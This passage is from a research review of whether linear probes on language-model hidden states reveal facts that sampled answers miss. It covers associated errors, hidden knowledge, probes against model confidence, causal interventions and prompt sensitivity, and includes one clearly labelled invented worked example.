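Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing. Cheang and colleagues called an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama produced 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

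The mix of answers depended heavily on how well known the person was, measured by monthly views of their Wikipedia page. In the least popular of three groups, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, 1% were associated errors and 5% were right. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were right. Associated errors thus made up about 1% of mistakes about the least popular people and 29% of mistakes about the most popular.

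The next table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from Llama's right answers, in AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Person's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

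Mistral's results were similar, with scores of 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true.

The probe's 0.93 on unassociated errors is only slightly above the 0.87 that page views alone achieve, so a probe can detect most of these errors from the person's obscurity. Popularity doesn't help detect associated errors, so the probe's 0.69 on them is weak but real evidence that it uses other information too.

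The labeling also guarantees some similarity between associated errors and right answers, because it selects errors in which the name strongly affects the output. In those errors, as in right answers, information about the person must reach the last token. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their tests of attention. As a separate check, they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and again found that right answers and associated errors depended on those states in similar ways.

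The distinction between associated and unassociated errors depends on how much the model uses the name in the question, not on whether its answers agree. A model that answered "John" whenever it didn't know who someone's child was would be perfectly consistent while ignoring the parent's name. Cheang and colleagues also drew five samples at temperature 0.7 for 200 questions of each kind. Consistency across the samples separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of about 0.84, but separated associated errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.62. Associated errors are therefore more consistent than unassociated ones, but somewhat less consistent than right answers.

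Nobody appears to have tested what an attribute probe predicts when the model makes errors like these. If the hidden state for Obama's name points toward Chicago, a probe for birthplaces might also predict Chicago. One could run a similar test for death years on Wang and colleagues' data by taking the people for whom all 20 sampled answers agree on a wrong year and checking whether the probe's prediction is closer to that year or to the true one. The test would need errors of a century or more, since half of Barenholtz's probe predictions were off by more than 95 years.

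### Probes against the model's own confidence

A probe is most useful in practice if it finds errors that the model's own confidence doesn't reveal. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), a separate work from the segment experiment, tested this on FinQA, a dataset of questions about companies' financial filings. Three models each answered roughly 6,100 questions, reasoning step by step. Wang sampled eight more answers per question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

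Linear probes then classified answers as right or wrong. The alternative methods used either the answer's token probabilities or the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true.

| AUROC | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers, best alternative | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Confident answers, probe before answering | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Confident answers, probe on the response | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
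| Other answers, best alternative | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.651 |
| Other answers, probe on the response | 0.722 | 0.730 | 0.715 |

The probe had a clear advantage on confident answers and a smaller one on the rest. It was especially useful when a model had found the right numbers but combined them wrongly or got the sign wrong.

Wang's study is also one of the few to directly compare decodability on consistent and inconsistent answers. Consistency made little difference to how well correctness could be decoded: the probe did slightly better on consistent answers for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly worse for Llama. Tan and colleagues found a large difference, but they compared inconsistent errors with correct answers in general, most of which were probably consistent, so a probe could succeed by detecting uncertainty. Wang compared right and wrong answers separately within the unanimous and non-unanimous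 groups, where detecting uncertainty would help a probe much less.

Requiring eight matching samples is not a very strict test, since an answer with a 90% probability passes 43% of the time, so the probe may still benefit from some leftover uncertainty. A probe on a randomly initialized copy of Qwen scored 0.625 on a smaller set of answers using only superficial features of the text. The gain over that baseline is much smaller than the gain over 0.5. On a second financial dataset, TAT-QA, the probes' lead was not clearly different from zero for two of the three models. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC and usually did worse than the model's own confidence.

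Gorbett and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether each claim was true and recorded the probability of "yes". They then kept the half of the claims whose probability was furthest from 0.5. If one-word answers were sampled repeatedly at temperature 1, they would agree most on these claims.

The probe's advantage depended on how often the confident answers were wrong. It was largest on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and where 39% of confident answers were wrong. The median gain in AUROC over the model's own confidence there was 0.18 for one kind of linear probe and 0.30 for another. On three other datasets, where 17% to 26% of confident answers were wrong, the median gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. The gains also varied by model. On TruthfulQA, they were only 0.03 and 0.06 for Llama 405B, but 0.36 and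 0.44 for Gemma 4 31B.

The large gains on TruthfulQA could partly come from the probes detecting the style of popular misconceptions, since Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on labeled claims from that dataset.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives further evidence that consistency and correctness are separate signals. One probe predicted whether the model would accept its own answer when asked to check it, and another predicted how reliably the model got the question right across 20 samples. Their weights were almost exactly perpendicular (cosine 0.007), though noise alone could cause this. Stronger evidence comes from a probe for errors, which raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the model's second answer was correct, even after accounting for sampled reliability, stated confidence and token probabilities.

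### Right answers that models almost never give

The opposite kind of mismatch is a fact that a probe can identify even though the model's answers give little sign of it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and define it precisely. They treat knowing a fact as a matter of ranking. Let $A$ be a set of right answers to a question, $W$ a set of plausible wrong ones, and $S$ a score that uses the model to rate an answer. The model's knowledge according to that score is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

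$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(w)]$$

If $K$ is 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and Gekhman and colleagues say the model fully knows the fact. They call a score external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one.

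They tested three instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, had another language model grade them, and added the right answer from the dataset if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state for the question and a candidate answer. The three external scores were the model's probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

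Their example is a question about which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B confused the two:

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
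| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76, so about three quarters of the samples would agree on the wrong company, yet the probe ranks both right answers first. That ranking is enough to count as full knowledge, although the probe gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, against 0.065 for "BMW Group", and rates even the best answer as slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

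The probe gave a higher average $K$ than any external score for every model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking it whether an answer was true worked fairly well. Many facts that seem hidden when a model has to write the answer can therefore be accessed by asking it a different question.

In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required that no differently worded right answer had appeared and that the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%. If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, its probability is, with 95% confidence, below about 0.3%, so these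 answers would almost never appear in 20 or even 100 samples.

Choosing answers with the probe improved accuracy modestly. Its average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for always choosing the most probable token, 22.0% for taking the most common of the 1,000 answers, and 22.3% for taking the answer with the highest probability. The samples included at least one right answer for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked a right one for only about half of those. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the dataset's answer had always been on the list, so most of the potential gain depends on getting the model to produce answers that it almost never gives.

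### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

A probe learns from labeled answers, so it may contribute some of the knowledge itself. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probe on about 2,000 separate questions and making sure that these did not reveal the facts in the test. The probe therefore can't have memorized, for example, who married a person in the test set.

The probe could still have learned patterns that apply to many questions. If a few big record labels account for many of the right answers in training, the probe can favor those labels for any song. This can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appeared for spouses, and hardly anyone is the right answer to two spouse questions. The probe might also combine other facts that the model encodes. If the hidden state indicates that a singer and a record label are both Brazilian, a probe that has learned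 to favor such matches can rank the right label first, even if the model never learned which label the singer was on.

Two controls would help measure these effects. The first is to give the probe the candidate answers without the question, which shows how well it can score by favoring common or well-formed names. The second is to add correct answers to other questions to the candidate list. These come from the same dataset and have the same style, but are wrong for the question being tested. If the probe often ranks one of them first, the 9% figure overstates how much knowledge the model encodes.

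The comparison may also favor the probe, which learns from thousands of labeled examples while the model answers without any. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Cognitive Dissonance*, an early study of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three datasets, by as much as 20 points on a set of factual claims. But when they trained GPT-2 XL on the labeled answers, it beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

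They also found that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on the set of factual claims and rare on two other datasets. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities improved on the probe alone in four of six tests, so each was right about some questions that the other got wrong.

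Sometimes the gap between a model's answers and what a probe can decode comes only from a misplaced answer threshold. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined a model with 0.6 billion parameters that judged whether conclusions followed from premises. The model answered "yes" every time, although a probe could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. The output probabilities also contained this information, since the model's preference for "yes" over "no" varied with the evidence, but the preference never fell far enough to change the answer. Adding four worked examples to the prompt shifted the preferences so that they fell on both sides of the threshold. This raised accuracy to 82%, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same.

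A misplaced threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on how the answers to one question rank against each other, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Such a shift doesn't change AUROC either, so the threshold can't explain the probes' lead on confident answers. But Gekhman and colleagues could test only three external scores, and their definition requires the probe to beat every possible one. A better prompt or a few examples might improve how the model ranks the answers, which would shrink the gap between the probe and the external scores. Their result is good evidence that models encode more than the usual ways of asking reveal, but the size of the gap is provisional.

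Information can also be easy to decode even when it has little to do with the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. A linear probe detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model they tested, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer. Because the probe had learned to detect errors, it probably gave nearly all the corrupted problems high scores, which left little variation for ranking them. A probe trained to predict the final outcome might have done better.

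Hidden knowledge is not quite a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The probe in *Inside-Out* reads a hidden state computed after the model has seen the candidate answer, whereas an attribute probe reads one computed from the name alone. Recognizing "Volvo Buses" as the right answer can be much easier than producing it from "Volvo B58". Gekhman and colleagues also did not sort their questions by how much the sampled answers varied. A direct counterexample would be a large group of names for which the model's answers vary widely but a probe accurately predicts the death years from the names alone. No one has yet reported such a group.

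## Deciding what a probe result says about a model's knowledge

A probe score and a set of sampled answers each have several possible explanations. Researchers can rule some of these out by considering both results together, but only if they also check whether the answers are correct and how much of the probe's score comes from the labels or the input text.

### From two measurements to a reading

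Suppose a researcher has sampled 20 answers about each person in a group of historical figures, and has trained a probe to predict the same people's death years. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Grade the answers against a reference book, as well as measuring how much they vary.
2. Convert the probe's R² into a typical error in years, using the standard deviation of the true death years.
3. Train a second predictor on the spelling of the names alone, with the same split, to get a text floor.
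4. Compare the probe's error with the error of the average sampled answer.
5. Repeat the sampling with two or three other wordings of the question.

The comparison with the average answer is easy to overlook. A probe trained on squared error estimates the average death year given the hidden state, whereas a sampled answer is one random draw. Suppose the answers follow the true distribution of death years given the hidden state, with variance $v$. The expected squared errors are then

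$$\text{one answer: } 2v, \qquad \text{average of } M \text{ answers: } v\left(1+\tfrac{1}{M}\right), \qquad \text{best possible probe: } v$$

With 20 answers, the average has a squared error of $1.05v$. A probe can therefore have half the squared error of a single answer without finding any information that is missing from the answers. If a few extreme answers distort the average, the median is a better choice.

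For yes-or-no questions, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* recommends a similar comparison between the probe and the model's margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If the margin ranks the cases well but the answers are bad, the answer threshold is in the wrong place. If the probe ranks them well and the margin doesn't, the information isn't reaching the output. If neither does, there is no sign that the model has worked out the answer. On the logic task, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and the probe had 0.964, so most of what the probe found was already in the output. On a task about where an ant ends up after four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance, so there was little sign that the model had worked out the answer.

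### Four outcomes

In this table, high decodability means that the probe does clearly better than the text floor.

| Answers and decodability | Likely reading | Rival reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, high | The hidden states contain the fact and the model can state it | The model repeats an error that the probe doesn't make, or the probe uses text clues that the floor missed | Grade the answers; test the probe on countries or periods left out of its training |
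| Consistent, low | The model has the fact, but the probe misses it | The model repeats an error or a default answer | Grade the answers; if they are right, try other layers and more training examples |
| Inconsistent, high | The hidden states contain more than the answers reveal | The answers are as good as the probe once averaged, or the question is ambiguous | Compare the probe with the average answer; clarify the question |
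| Inconsistent, low | The hidden states lack the fact | The probe has too few examples, wrong labels or labels that are too close together | Train on several amounts of data; check a sample of labels |

Right answers should count for more than a bad probe score. If a model gives the correct year for hundreds of obscure people, with no reference material in the prompt, it must have learned those years, even if a probe can't recover them. Wrong answers are much weaker evidence that the model lacks a fact. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

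Saying that a model "encodes" something requires a stricter test than a good probe score. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses the word only if the probe's output reverses when a small change to the question reverses the right answer, and if control directions in the hidden state do no better than chance. One could adapt this test to death years by using people with similar names. A probe that gives Thomas Cromwell (died 1540) and Oliver Cromwell (died 1658) nearly the same year is probably relying on the surname.

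### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Group A consists of twentieth-century politicians and group B of clergy who died between 600 and 1300.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Response entropy | 0.3 nats | 2.6 nats |
| Probe R² | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of death years | 25 years | 200 years |
| Text floor (R²) | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Probe's typical error | 20 years | 100 years |
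| Share of the floor's squared error that the probe removes | 33% | 17% |

Based on the first two rows, a researcher would put group A under "consistent, low" and group B under "inconsistent, high". This would look like a clear counterexample to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, since the probe's R² is twice as high on the group with inconsistent answers.

The label spread and the floor change this. The probe's typical error is five times as large for the clergy, and their R² is higher only because their death years cover seven centuries. Names such as Æthelwold became rare after the Norman Conquest, so spelling alone can give a floor of 0.70 for R² in this example, and the hidden states add only 0.05. A bootstrap, which recalculates both scores on many random resamples of the test names, would show whether that gap is more than noise. Group B now belongs under "inconsistent, low".

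Group A is harder to interpret. The probe removes a third of the floor's squared error, a real but modest gain, and an error of 20 years is useless for someone who wants the exact date. If grading shows that nearly all of the answers are right, the model has the dates and a linear probe recovers only a rough version of them. If most of the answers are wrong, the model is repeating errors, and the probe's modest score is no reason to think the model has the right dates.

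Suppose also that the average of the 20 answers in group B has a typical error of 95 years. The model's averaged answers are then slightly more accurate than the probe, so there is no sign of hidden knowledge about the clergy.

The source of the text can matter a lot when interpreting a probe result. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognize medical emergencies in 400 patient messages. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, yet the model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards. But a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that detected only whether the physician had written the text would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe probably detects more than that, and scoring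 it separately on the 200 physician-written cases would be the simplest way to find out.

### Sampling before labeling

Wang and colleagues suggest using response uncertainty to find concepts worth probing. This takes little compute, since 20 answers for each of 100 items is only 2,000 short replies. But it saves money only where labels are expensive, and someone who already has the labels, such as a table of death years, can just train the probe.

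The screen would reject facts that a probe can find but the model seldom states. It would also accept concepts on which the model consistently repeats errors. It is especially unsuitable for base models, whose replies can be disorganized even when a probe fits well. A researcher can estimate how much the screen misses by labeling and probing a random sample of the rejected concepts. If none of 20 sampled concepts is decodable, as many as 14% of all rejected concepts could still be decodable, at 95% confidence.

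Wang and colleagues also propose using response uncertainty in place of probing when hidden states are unavailable, as they are for most commercial models. This is a sensible way to compare large sets of questions. But response uncertainty doesn't show whether the model lacks the information or fails to retrieve it, and a correlation across segments of thousands of names is weak evidence about any one person.

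If the company exposes token probabilities, these are often a better substitute for a probe. In the logic experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.989 for a probe. The visible text can also be enough. When models had to write out a conclusion instead of answering yes or no, a predictor using ten simple features of the answer, such as its length, predicted the 4-billion-parameter model's correctness better than a hidden-state probe did (0.947 against 0.818 under strict grading). These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without internal access.

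### Training on confident inputs

Response uncertainty could also help choose a probe's training data. Hidden states are more likely to contain the date for names with consistent answers, but a probe trained only on those names can fail badly on uncertain ones, even if their hidden states contain useful information.

A simple model of the problem shows why. Suppose the hidden state provides an estimate $x$ of the death year $y$, equal to the true year plus random noise. With $s$ for the standard deviation of the death years and $\sigma$ for that of the noise, the best linear prediction is

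$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + b\,(x - \bar{y}), \qquad b = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When the noise is small, $b$ is close to 1 and the prediction stays close to $x$. When the noise is large, the best prediction is much closer to the average year. Let $s$ be 50 years in both groups, and let $\sigma$ be 10 years for confident names and 60 years for uncertain ones. With plenty of training data, the results are:

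| Training names | R² on confident names | R² on uncertain names |
|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 0.96 | −0.33 |
| Uncertain only | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Half of each | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The probe trained on confident names does worse on uncertain ones than a constant guess. A probe trained on the uncertain names would have an R² of 0.41, but a researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the dates are missing from the model. Training on both kinds of names avoids most of this failure, though it lowers the score on confident names. In practice the shift could be worse, because uncertain names may also come from different countries and centuries.

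Correctness probes are also hard to train on questions a model answers confidently, because few of those answers are wrong. Harder questions produce more errors but can be expensive to write. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* estimates that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $120,000 to make. A probe trained on easier questions may be overconfident on hard ones. Anyone who plans to use a probe on uncertain inputs should keep some labeled ones for testing, even if there are too few for training.

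### Information that doesn't drive the answer

A probe can be accurate even if the information it reads has no effect on the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the target, or that later layers may never use what the probe detects. To test whether the information affects the answer, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

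Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with two-layer models trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. A probe could also estimate how many brackets were open, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number. Removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket reduced it by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link reduced it by about one point. Further tests suggested that the decoded directions do help to direct attention, so it would be too strong to call them unused. But the probe scores could not have been used to predict that removing these directions would leave accuracy intact.

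*Decodability is Not Causality* applied a similar test to Gemma 2 9B, which was told to answer wrongly when labeling factual statements true or false. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It ranked 16,384 features twice, once by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth and once by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

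Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing features high on both lists then changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for those high only for the probe.

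Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, since the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the output. The probe ranking also ignored how active each feature was. Features selected with activity taken into account changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the features most closely aligned with the probe. The experiment is therefore good evidence against inferring a model's reasoning from the largest weights in a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe's information is irrelevant to the answer.

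There is evidence that the birth-year information in a model's hidden states affects its answers. Heinzerling and Inui found directions in the hidden states that predicted the birth year a model would give (*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, 2024). When they changed the hidden states along these directions, the model's answers changed accordingly, though the changes often had large side effects on other numeric attributes.

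This makes birth years a good test of the probes themselves. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) trains probes on the birth years of people born in the twentieth century, using hidden states from the smallest Llama-2 model. The prompt ends with "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gives the decade. With $P(d)$ for the probability of digit $d$, the expected decade is

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d)$$

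A researcher can shift the hidden state along a probe's direction and check whether this number moves. A direction that works is known to exist, so a failure points to a problem with the probe. The paper reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to rely on features that fail such tests. The same check would be easy to run on death years, and would be the natural next step for anyone claiming that a model uses the date the probe finds.

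A probe may help users decide when to distrust a model even if it can't be used to correct the model's answers. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least 60% of samples but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could recognize these failures somewhat better than chance, but none of 29 ways of shifting the hidden states reliably improved accuracy. A separate probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.61 on new questions, modest but better than the five uncertainty scores Liu compared it with. Basu and colleagues had a little more success with shifting hidden states. Their best method corrected 24% of the missed emergencies but caused the model to miss 6% of those it had previously caught.

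### How stable the verdict is

The outcome can also depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the fact. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. These included token probability, stated confidence, a classifier trained on hidden states and an extra option reading "none of the above". They then added spaces or typos, shuffled the options or included one worked example.

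For Llama 3.1 8B, adding spaces changed the hidden-state classifier's verdict on a quarter of the questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The model's answers barely changed, with 94% staying the same among the questions that the classifier accepted both times. Shuffling the options is a less clean test because it often changes the answer, and a method that judges whether a particular answer is right should sometimes change its verdict when the answer changes.

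The methods also contradicted one another. On a set of commonsense questions, stated confidence and the "none of the above" option agreed on only 7% of verdicts for Mistral 7B, though they agreed on 54% for MMLU. Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so noise alone can't explain the 7%. Agreement can easily fall that low if one method accepts nearly every question and the other rejects nearly every one, and Zhao and colleagues did find very different rejection rates. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from where the cutoffs are set. Comparing how the methods rank the questions would show whether they also disagree about which ones the model is more likely to know.

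Unfamiliar material in the prompt may also make a model's answers less stable. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again with 100 invented statements before the question. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up names, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates.

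The models often stopped accepting true statements that they had accepted before. For city locations, the median share they stopped accepting was 51% to 53% after statements with made-up names and 17% to 27% after statements from fiction. For word definitions, it was 49% to 67% after made-up names and 29% to 34% after fiction. Probe results were far more stable. When Dies and colleagues retrained a linear probe with the invented statements labeled as true, it stopped accepting fewer than 8% of the true statements in every domain.

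The prompting test gave the model new text, which changes its hidden states, while the probe test kept the hidden states the same and changed only the probe's training labels. The results therefore don't show that a model's internal state stays stable while its answers change. A fairer comparison would apply the original probe to the hidden states that the model computes after reading the invented statements.

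The experiment also varied the familiarity of the invented statements but not of the true ones, so it doesn't directly test whether beliefs about obscure entities are less stable. Rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine", were a recurring theme among the rejected true statements in 15 of the 21 models, which hints that they are, but this analysis was exploratory and a language model proposed the themes. A direct test would sort the true statements by entity frequency, keep the invented text the same, and compare how often the models stop accepting statements about common and rare entities.
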